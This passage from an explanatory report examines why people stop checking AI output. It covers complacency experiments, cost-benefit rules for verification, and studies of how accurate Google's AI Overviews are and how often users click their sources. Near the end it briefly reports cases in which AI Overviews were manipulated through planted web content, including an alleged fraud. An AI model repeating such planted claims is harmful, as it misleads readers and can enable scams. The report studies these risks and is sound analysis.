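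A manager reviewing a financial report is in a different position from the participants in both main experiments. In one, the puzzles contained everything needed to check the chatbot's answer, so participants could reject a wrong answer by doing the arithmetic. In the other, participants couldn't work out facts such as the color of a uniform by reasoning, and the experimenters didn't record whether anyone looked the answers up. The manager can't work out the company's revenue by reasoning either, but has the filing available. Whether the manager catches the $94.2 billion figure therefore depends mainly on whether they open the filing, which neither experiment measured.

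The stakes also differ, because participants in the puzzle and film experiments had little money to gain or lose, and physicians in the trials had no real patients. People whose names go on a report might check more carefully, as the payment results suggest. But the testers in Anthropic's permission study were professionals doing paid work, and they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

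Errors were also far more common in the experiments than most firms would tolerate. The advice was wrong about half the time for Shaw and Nave's participants, almost always on the film questions, and on 12 of 40 mammograms once the radiologists had come to trust it. A workflow might produce one wrong figure in a hundred. People who see few errors may pay less attention, so the experiments could overstate how well people would catch rare errors.

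The break-even point of 36% shouldn't be carried over at all. It is low because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Suppose an analyst extracts 98% of figures correctly without AI. With a correct figure from the AI, the analyst ends up with the right one 99.5% of the time. With a wrong figure, the analyst catches and corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The break-even point is then

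(98 − 60) ÷ (99.5 − 60) ≈ 96%

An AI that was right 95% of the time would make this analyst slightly less accurate, though the firm might accept that to save time. If the analyst corrected 90% of the AI's wrong figures instead of 60%, the break-even point would fall to about 84%, and the same AI would make the analyst more accurate.

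## Why do people stop checking, and when is that reasonable?

People stop checking AI output mainly because checking takes time and attention from other work, and because most checks find nothing wrong. Whether it is reasonable to stop depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm an error would do, and how likely a check is to catch it.

### Attention goes to other work

Much of the early research on complacency came from aviation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers manually steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated routine monitored the instruments for faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

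After about 20 minutes, volunteers were much worse at catching the routine's failures if its detection rate was constant than if it varied. When they only had to watch the instruments, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks and no reason to revise their opinion of the routine.

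Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. In the filing example, a manager would probably compare reports with filings well if that were their only job, but one who signs reports between meetings is more like the volunteers who also had to fly the aircraft.

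Rare errors can mislead even people who do check. Suppose 2% of the extracted figures are wrong, and a manager checks one figure in each of 50 reports but notices only half of the wrong figures they check. The chance of finding nothing in all 50 reports is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). The manager could then conclude in good faith that the workflow doesn't make mistakes.

Errors can also be harder to spot when they are rare. In visual searches, such as screening baggage X-rays, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Reading a report for anything suspicious is a search of this kind. Comparing a figure with the filing should be less vulnerable to this effect, because the two numbers either match or don't.

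### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

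Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. The recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table covers those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups combine the no-AI average with the estimated effect of each system.

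| System | Stated accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| "Bad" AI | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| "Good" AI | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| "Perfect" AI | Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the "Good" AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the "Bad" AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, which suggests that the "Bad" AI made people slow down rather than that the "Good" AI made them careless. Some of the extra time may have gone into resolving disagreements, since an AI that is wrong more often will contradict a competent recruiter more often. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between groups.

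The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the "Good" and "Bad" groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored accuracy on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence, where the "Bad" group's lead was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy result.

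Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling of Dell'Acqua's study from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though not significantly.

In Dell'Acqua's study, the "Good" AI alone was right about 85% of the time, over 10 points better than the recruiters who used it. Those recruiters lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice. Recruiters whose AI was almost always right, and who knew it, still overruled it often enough to score only 84.8%. Dell'Acqua argues that a firm may get better results by pairing people with a less accurate AI, but if accuracy on this task were all that mattered, the firm should have used the "Good" AI without the recruiters. In real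 hiring, recruiters may know things about a candidate that the AI doesn't, and then their attention would be worth more.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Dell'Acqua explains reduced effort with a mathematical model in which everyone behaves rationally. A recruiter can either act on the AI's signal or make the effort to find out the truth. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of finding out the truth subtracts 0.10. If the AI's signal leaves a 12% chance of error, the recruiter should investigate, because investigating is worth 0.90 and trusting the AI is worth only 0.88. If a better AI leaves an 8% chance of error, trusting it is worth 0.92, so the recruiter should stop investigating. The recruiter is then better off, even though accuracy falls from 100% to 92%.

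The same reasoning gives a rule for any check. A check is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss that a caught error would have caused and *c* is the cost of checking. With a 2% error rate, a 50% detection rate and a $500 loss, a check is worth

0.02 × 0.50 × $500 = $5

If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, $5 pays for five minutes of checking. Looking up one revenue figure in the filing would be worthwhile, but spending an hour on it wouldn't.

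The rule also shows when to stop. After one check that catches half of the errors, about 1% of the figures are still wrong. A second, independent check with the same detection rate would therefore be worth only about $2.50. If each check costs $3, the manager should do only one.

The formula leaves out some harms and benefits of checking. A checker can wrongly change correct figures, and that harm should count against the check. But checks also help the firm estimate its error rate, which it needs to decide how much checking to do later. A firm that stops checking completely loses its best way of noticing that a new model or a different kind of filing has raised the error rate.

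People can also misjudge the loss from an error, even if they have dealt with errors before. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors cost about $50 each and the remaining one costs $45,000. The average is about $500, so a check is still worth $5. But someone who has dealt with 30 errors has a 74% chance of never having seen an expensive one. Anyone who hasn't seen one would put the average loss at $50 and value the same check at 50 cents.

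### Better models, similar risk

To illustrate how less checking can offset a better model, suppose a firm's old model gets 10% of figures wrong and its staff catch 80% of those errors. The share of figures that are still wrong in the finished reports is

10% × (1 − 0.80) = 2.0%

The firm then switches to a model that gets only 2% wrong. Its staff become less careful and catch 13.6% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. The share that escapes is now

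2% × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.7%

The new model makes 80% fewer errors, but the number of errors that reach the reader falls by only about 14%. The detection rates are assumptions, and the 13.6% comes from a different task, so the example shows only what could happen.

Given the same numbers, checking less can be reasonable. If the staff stopped checking altogether, 2.0% of figures would be wrong, the same as before, and the firm would save all the time it had spent on checks. But if the new model had improved less and got 5% of figures wrong, the staff would still have to catch 60% of the errors to keep the final rate at 2.0%.

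An unchanged risk doesn't justify the lower level of checking, however. At a loss of $500 per error, raising detection from 13.6% back to 80% would be worth about $6.64 per figure. If the extra care costs less than that, the firm should pay for it. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice than the old ones, as they were with the strongest models in Microsoft's editing experiment.

### What counts as complacency?

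Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. A person watching several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that the person looked less often.

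The cockpit experiment provides some evidence against this objection. People whose routine varied caught more failures while doing the same other tasks, so the people with the constant routine could probably have caught more too. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra attention would have hurt their steering and fuel management.

Offices rarely have such a standard, because few firms know their error rate, their detection rate or the cost of an error. Even the low detection rate of Anthropic's testers doesn't prove they were complacent, since skimming the requests had no bad consequences for them.

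Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), define AI complacency differently, as an employee's tendency to intentionally neglect to check AI output even when it contains factual errors. They distinguish it from over-reliance, which they attribute to a belief that the AI knows better. In their account, a complacent employee may know that the output could be wrong but prioritizes other work.

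This definition depends on what the employee intended, whereas Moray and Inagaki's test depends on how much checking would have been best. A manager who deliberately skips a check that costs $10 and is worth $5 would be complacent according to Le and Kunz but not according to Moray and Inagaki. A manager who means to check an important figure but gets distracted and forgets would be complacent only according to Moray and Inagaki. The test based on costs and benefits is more useful for a firm deciding how much checking it needs. Intention matters more when the firm is choosing a remedy, because a reminder may help someone who forgot but not someone who decided that checking wasn't worth the time.

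Intention is also hard to observe. Le and Kunz treat accepting a wrong output without thorough checking as a sign of deliberate neglect, but someone who read the output carefully and missed the error would accept it too. They therefore also asked participants to rate their own complacency, but these ratings depend on people being willing and able to describe it.

### Who answers for the mistake?

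The person checking may not bear the full loss in the formula. If a wrong figure costs the firm $500 but causes the manager only $100 worth of trouble, a check worth $5 to the firm is worth $1 to the manager. If the check takes $2 worth of the manager's time, it is reasonable for the manager to skip it, even though the firm would be better off if they did it.

Le and Kunz argue that people become complacent mainly because nobody holds them accountable for checking. They ran six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants, who imagined themselves in jobs such as running a clothing shop's social media campaign. In that scenario, participants reviewed four AI-written posts, two of which contradicted the client's instructions, for example by saying the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager,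 while others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

Participants who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept the false posts. Participants who rated themselves one point higher on complacency had about 75% higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours. A separate experiment with 160 retail workers found the same pattern.

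The results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than random assignment would usually provide, because the analysis relied on how accountable people said they felt. In the social media experiment, the instructions changed that feeling only slightly, from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale. By Le and Kunz's estimates, that difference would change the odds of accepting a false post by only about 7% through its effect on complacency. They found no other significant effect of accountability on those decisions.

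Their other experiments fit the explanations based on attention and shared responsibility. Feeling less accountable was most strongly linked to complacency when participants imagined a complex task and a heavy workload, and the link wasn't significant when either complexity or workload was low. In another scenario, about scheduling clinic appointments, complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if they worked in a team, but not if they worked alone. The team version also described errors as more disruptive, so participants should have been more willing to check if they had considered only the stakes. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect somebody else to catch the mistake.

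The type of accountability may also matter. In a scenario about warranty claims, more complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong output when the company judged them on following its procedure. Complacency had no significant link to accepting wrong output when the company judged them on the result. All of these jobs were imagined, so participants faced no real manager or customer.

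The same expectation can arise in the filing example. The manager who signs may assume that the review step compared the figures with the filing, while the designer of that step may have assumed that the manager would do it.

### Warm answers and fixed habits

Clumsy writing from a colleague can be a sign of haste, but a model's fluent writing gives readers no such warning.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a friendly tone makes people less likely to check. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the suggestions were wrong. Roughly half of the participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers with emojis, enthusiasm and an offer of more help. Everyone could search the web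 or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

The chatbot's warmth didn't significantly change whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. It had no significant effect on how many of those questions people got right, possibly because some people who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer chose the chatbot's instead.

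In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, checking seemed to be more of a personal habit than a response to the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one source other than AI for each of the six questions, and 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but the researchers measured trust after the questions, so the experiment may have affected it.

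The true share of people who never check is probably higher. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, as people who don't check would tend to do. Participants may also have checked more than usual because they knew the extension was recording their browsing and each question came with a web search button.

Money can't explain why so many people checked every answer. Participants earned 10 pence per correct answer, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so a perfect check earned them at most 5 pence extra on average. That is about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. People may have checked because they were curious, wanted to be right or thought the researchers expected it.

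Checking also didn't clearly help. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate, while those who consulted more AI sources were. This doesn't show that web searches are useless, because the researchers chose questions with confusing or contradictory search results, and people may search more when they are already struggling. But it does show why the detection rate belongs in the formula, since opening five pages that repeat the same mistake takes time without catching it.

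### From trained operators to everyone else

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, question whether the classic findings apply to chatbot users. They argue that those findings come only from studies of trained operators working in limited domains. An operator might have one system that gathers information and another that recommends a decision. Generative AI can gather the information, analyze it, choose an answer and specify what to do, all at once and on any subject. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the older effects will persist, grow stronger or change form.

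The effect of competing tasks seems the most likely to carry over. People have limited attention with or without training, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts. Le and Kunz's results on workload are consistent with this, though they come only from imagined jobs.

The effect of constant reliability is harder to apply to chatbots. A chatbot's reliability varies widely by topic. It may be excellent at explaining photosynthesis and poor at recalling a small company's costs. This variation may not keep people alert, as the cockpit experiment would suggest, because the volunteers in that experiment could see the routine's failures on their instruments. A chatbot's false answer about an obscure company may look just like a true one about photosynthesis, and users who can't see the difference may treat the chatbot as uniformly reliable.

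Untrained users may also be worse at detecting errors when they do check. A pilot knows what a normal instrument reading is, and the manager in the filing example can at least open the filing. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar legal problem may not know what a wrong answer looks like or where to find a right one. Even if the potential loss is large, their own check may catch too little to be worth doing. It would then make more sense to ask a lawyer than to reread the answer.

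## How do AI search summaries compare?

An AI search summary is about the simplest case of AI output reaching someone who may not check it. A model reads some web pages and writes an answer with links to them. Google's version, AI Overviews, usually appears above the ordinary search results, and by Google's count more than 2 billion people use it. Researchers have measured how often these summaries are wrong and what people do after seeing one, using far more data than most studies of AI workflows.

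### Accuracy on hard questions

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald also ran the article, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October and 91% in February. But the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February.

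Some of these figures rest on far fewer searches. Oumi analyzed only overviews whose links all led to specific passages it could find, according to its own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). That left 1,609 overviews in the Gemini 3 round, of which 91% were correct. The rise from 37% to 56% is based on only the 158 questions that produced usable overviews in both rounds.

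| Result on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 37% | 56% |

The 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all answers. The Times described them as shares of the correct answers, which would be about 42% and 60%. The main conclusion still holds. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, even with 158 questions, and in the larger Gemini 3 sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) contained something that the links didn't support.

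Oumi applied a stricter standard to support than to correctness. An overview was correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, but fully supported only if every claim in it was supported. An overview that gave the right opening date for a museum and added an unsupported remark about the building would be both correct and ungrounded. Oumi also compared each claim only with the linked passage and the page's title and address, so a claim could fail even if a reader who opened the page would find the evidence in another paragraph.

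Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that its questions don't resemble real searches. Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version of it are within about 3% of each other. That is a good reply, but it doesn't address the second objection, because the corrected version uses a subset of the same questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so 9% probably overestimates how often overviews get ordinary factual questions wrong.

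Oumi also used models as judges, with GPT-5 assessing correctness and one of its own models assessing support. People checked some of the verdicts and found few mistakes, but Webb gives results for a sample of only 25 accurate overviews.

A more basic problem, according to The Decoder, is that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. In one error described in the Times article, the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the overview's three sources, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact and a Wikipedia page gave both years. Somebody who read all three might have made the same mistake.

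Another error was a hallucination that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member, so anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake.

### Claims about trending topics

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches instead of test questions. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google and collected 7,583 overviews. A model split the overviews into individual claims and checked each one against the full text of the cited pages.

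| Result | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagreed | 1.4% |

In one contradiction, an overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people relabeled 100 of the model's verdicts and, after resolving their disagreements, agreed with 98 of them.

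The figure of 11% for claims without proper support is probably an overestimate. The researchers couldn't collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the 11% figure, because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

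In Oumi's test, by contrast, 33% of claims lacked support. The difference is probably due to Oumi's harder questions and its use of short passages instead of whole pages. The two studies' results are similar when measured by overview instead of by claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 42% of overviews had support for every claim, and Oumi found that 39% were correct and fully supported. The overviews in Oumi's test contained only about 3 claims each, compared with 13 in the other study, so each had fewer claims that could lack support.

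Unsupported claims also cluster, so some overviews have none and others have several. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported, roughly half the measured share. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported.

Better sources would not necessarily solve the problem. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery rated the websites cited in overviews as more credible, on average, than the other results on the page, but found almost no relationship between the credibility of an overview's sources and how faithfully it reported them. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the credibility of the cited websites, using a different ratings database and a fixed set of queries from 2024 and 2025.

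In May 2026, after both accuracy studies, Google added more advanced AI to its search box and let people ask follow-up questions under each overview. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes tests from May 19 to July 1, 2026, on accounts set up for children. AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, both gave different answers when the same question was repeated, and their answers sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Sometimes they recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

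The testers also identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or medical referral, and AI Overviews provided one for 58% of them. Most of these failures are omissions rather than hallucinations, and the testers chose the prompts to look for dangerous answers, so we can't use the results to update the 91% figure, which is best read as applying to February 2026.

### How many errors an hour?

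According to the Times article, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, sets out the assumptions behind such a figure. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. If half of them produce an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, the number of wrong answers is

5 trillion × 0.5 × 0.09 = 225 billion a year

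or about 26 million an hour.

The assumption that half of searches produce an overview is uncertain but reasonable. Aral and colleagues got overviews for 67% of their US queries in 2025, up from 42% of the same queries in 2024. The trending searches produced them only 13.7% of the time, partly because few were questions; overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. The best guide is people's own searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded volunteers' searches in early 2026, and about 41% produced an overview. The volunteers all used desktop computers in the United States, so the worldwide share could differ.

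The assumed error rate matters more. The table shows the number of wrong answers an hour at Oumi's 9% and at a hypothetical 1%.

| Share of searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 7 million | 0.8 million |
| 41% (volunteers' own searches) | 21 million | 2.3 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 26 million | 2.9 million |
| 67% (fixed set of US queries) | 34 million | 3.8 million |

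The 26 million figure is correct only if real searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, and most are probably easier. But false details in otherwise correct overviews would add to the total, and many searches have no single right answer. The calculation supports an estimate of at least hundreds of thousands of errors an hour, and probably millions, but nothing more precise. It also counts every error Google displays, including those that nobody reads or believes.

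### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who let researchers track them. They made 68,879 different searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
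| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These percentages alone don't show that summaries reduce clicking. Questions are more likely than other searches to produce a summary, and people may have less reason to click after asking a simple question. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. They found that the differences remained significant, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Pew had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. It also counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary.

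To test for causal effects, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

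The marketing news site PPC Land reports the results from the paper's June 2026 revision. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks per search on ordinary results, 39.8% fewer than the 0.62 made by people whose overviews were hidden. With overviews, 73% of searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without them. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

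Of every 100 such searches, 46 would lead to an outside website if no overview appeared, compared with 27 when one does. Most of the 19 lost visits were probably not attempts to verify an answer, because people who don't see a summary have to open a page to find one. The experiment is strong evidence that overviews lead people to read fewer sources, but only weak evidence that people verify less.

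People gave Google similar ratings for satisfaction and information quality whether or not they saw AI overviews. If they had noticed many errors in the overviews, hiding the overviews should have raised the ratings. The overviews may have contained few errors, or people may have failed to notice them.

### Why not clicking isn't the same as believing

A person may leave a search page without clicking because they ignored the summary, already half knew the answer or only wanted to check a spelling. They can also find an error without leaving the page. The Times article describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but Punwasi saw a headline about the death directly below it. Pew's data would not distinguish someone who then closed the browser from someone who believed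 the overview.

In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) admits to usually typing a question and trusting whatever the AI replies, despite covering AI as a reporter. Click records can't show how common this habit is.

It can also be sensible not to check a summary. If opening a source takes 20 seconds and a person's time is worth $18 an hour, each check costs 10 cents. Suppose 9% of summaries are wrong and opening a source reveals half of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $2.20. If 1% are wrong, the threshold is $20. Someone looking up a drug dose therefore has a reason to open the source, while most people looking up an actor's age do not.

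Clicking doesn't prove that somebody checked, either. They may want to read more about the subject, or the page may not settle the matter, as with the Bob Marley museum. The 1% click rate for cited sources is therefore an upper limit on how often people check a summary by opening them. If people are no more likely to open a source when the summary is wrong, about 99% of wrong summaries aren't checked this way, however good the sources are. People may catch some of the errors in other ways, as Punwasi did.

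Chat assistants also cite sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 students used these references while judging the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students were given no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates were below 25% for every assistant, and ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

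The 12% could be a share of references or a share of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked 12% of references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable check. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they accepted or rejected the other 88% without opening a source, even though their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania favor the interpretation that students relied on how plausible the answers seemed. The study had only 12 students and used assistants from mid-2025, so it supports further investigation but doesn't provide an estimate for the public.

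### Links, trust and opinions

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) directly asked a representative sample of 4,927 US adults how much they trusted search results. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. All the text came from AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as AI search and others as traditional search.

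On average, people trusted the same text less when they believed AI had written it. This result is less secure than the others because it lost statistical significance in one of the robustness tests. Participants were also less willing to share AI results with a friend, and that finding held up.

Adding links to the AI answers raised trust, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Most participants therefore seem to have taken links as a sign of quality without checking where they led. Although links let readers check an answer, they may also make checking seem less necessary. Relying on the presence of links is reasonable if the linked pages usually support the text, but Oumi found that more than half of correct overviews made at least one claim that the linked passages didn't support.

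People who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Li and Aral didn't assign people to trust or distrust the answers, so this is only a correlation. They also measured trust in the answers and not whether participants were right, so the study can't show over-reliance. Most of the questions were about policies people disagree on.

Aral and colleagues summarize two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with traditional search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

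Summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that emphasized either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward their position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the no-summary group to about the 60th.

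Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had small effects on these that were not significant on their own. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. As in the film trivia experiment, where advice appeared automatically, participants hadn't asked for the summary. An accurate summary should sometimes change people's minds, but the effect is a concern when a summary is wrong or one-sided and the reader doesn't look further.

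### Summaries and workflows side by side

The table compares AI Overviews with workflows such as the filing example.

| | AI search summary | Multi-step workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | One, as far as the user can see | Several (four in the filing example) |
| Visible sources | Links beside the answer, typically about eight | Only those that the designer passes on to the final report |
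| Who sees intermediate results | Users see other search results, but not exactly what the model read | Usually the next model, and a person only if someone arranges it |
| Measured error | 9% of answers to hard questions wrong; up to 11% of claims on trending topics unsupported | No general rate; 61% of planted false figures survived one unchecked workflow |
| Measured checking | People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits | Testers rejected about 14% of planted dangerous commands |
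| Consequence of an error | A reader is misled, and many readers may see similar errors | Later steps build on the error, and someone may sign the result |

Each study counted something different, so the two columns don't show which system is more accurate or which users are more careful. For instance, opening a source is an attempt to check, while rejecting a dangerous command is a successful check. The errors in the summaries were generated by the AI, but the researchers planted the false figures and the commands.

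The comparison is more useful for showing what makes checking possible. A search summary is unusually easy to check, because the sources are one click away and competing results are on the same page, yet few people click. Checking may take the manager in the filing example longer, since it may mean finding the filing and then the right row in it. But the manager also has more to lose, and signing reports is part of the job, so the 1% figure can't be applied to workflows. Outsiders can also audit Google's summaries because the links are public, whereas only the firm can audit its own workflow, and only if it keeps the intermediate results.

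An error in one summary often does little harm, but it can do serious harm. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Manipulating an overview can be easy. The Times article reports that Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post claiming he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and Google was repeating the claim a day later.

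Germain's overview was grounded, because its source contained the claim. Opening the link would only have shown the same claim, as with a misprinted filing. The women in the fraud case needed a source that the man couldn't write, such as a team's official list of players.

Responsibility for errors may also fall on different people. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling against Google, which produced the summaries. In the court filings and the consulting report, the lawyers and consultants who passed on AI errors were penalized. If providers have to pay for false summaries, they have a reason to catch errors that readers have little reason to look for.

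### Why 91% doesn't predict a five-step workflow

It is tempting to put the 91% into the *p*ⁿ formula and conclude that a workflow with five steps would succeed

0.91⁵ ≈ 62%

of the time. The 62% does answer a narrower question. If a person looks up five facts as hard as SimpleQA's in AI Overviews, and errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is 62%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 55%, if no two of the answers are ever wrong together, to 91%, if they are always wrong together.

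The 91% covers a whole process in which Google finds pages, selects passages and writes an answer. Raising it to the fifth power treats a five-step workflow as five of these searches. But most steps in the filing example work from supplied figures, and that should go wrong less often than finding an obscure fact. The steps also depend on one another, and a gate between them could repair some errors.

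The choice of 91% is questionable because it covers only the answer to the question. If the next step used every claim in the overview, Oumi's 39% for overviews that were correct and fully supported might be more relevant. Raising 39% to the fifth power gives a prediction of less than 1%, compared with 62% when starting from 91%. A firm would learn more from running its own five steps on a few hundred filings and counting how many reports are correct.

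## What makes people check better?

People catch more AI errors when they can see the relevant source text, or when they have to think about a question before accepting the AI's answer. But many remedies also make people reject more correct output, because they lower trust in all output without making people much better at telling which output is correct.

A fair test of whether people check better measures both the share of wrong output they reject and the share of correct output they accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following AI advice when it helps and not following it when it doesn't. Suppose a warning leads a reviewer to reject 60% of wrong figures instead of 40%, but to accept only 70% of correct figures instead of 90%. If 5 of every 100 figures are wrong, the reviewer catches one more error per 100 figures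 but also rejects 19 more correct ones.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

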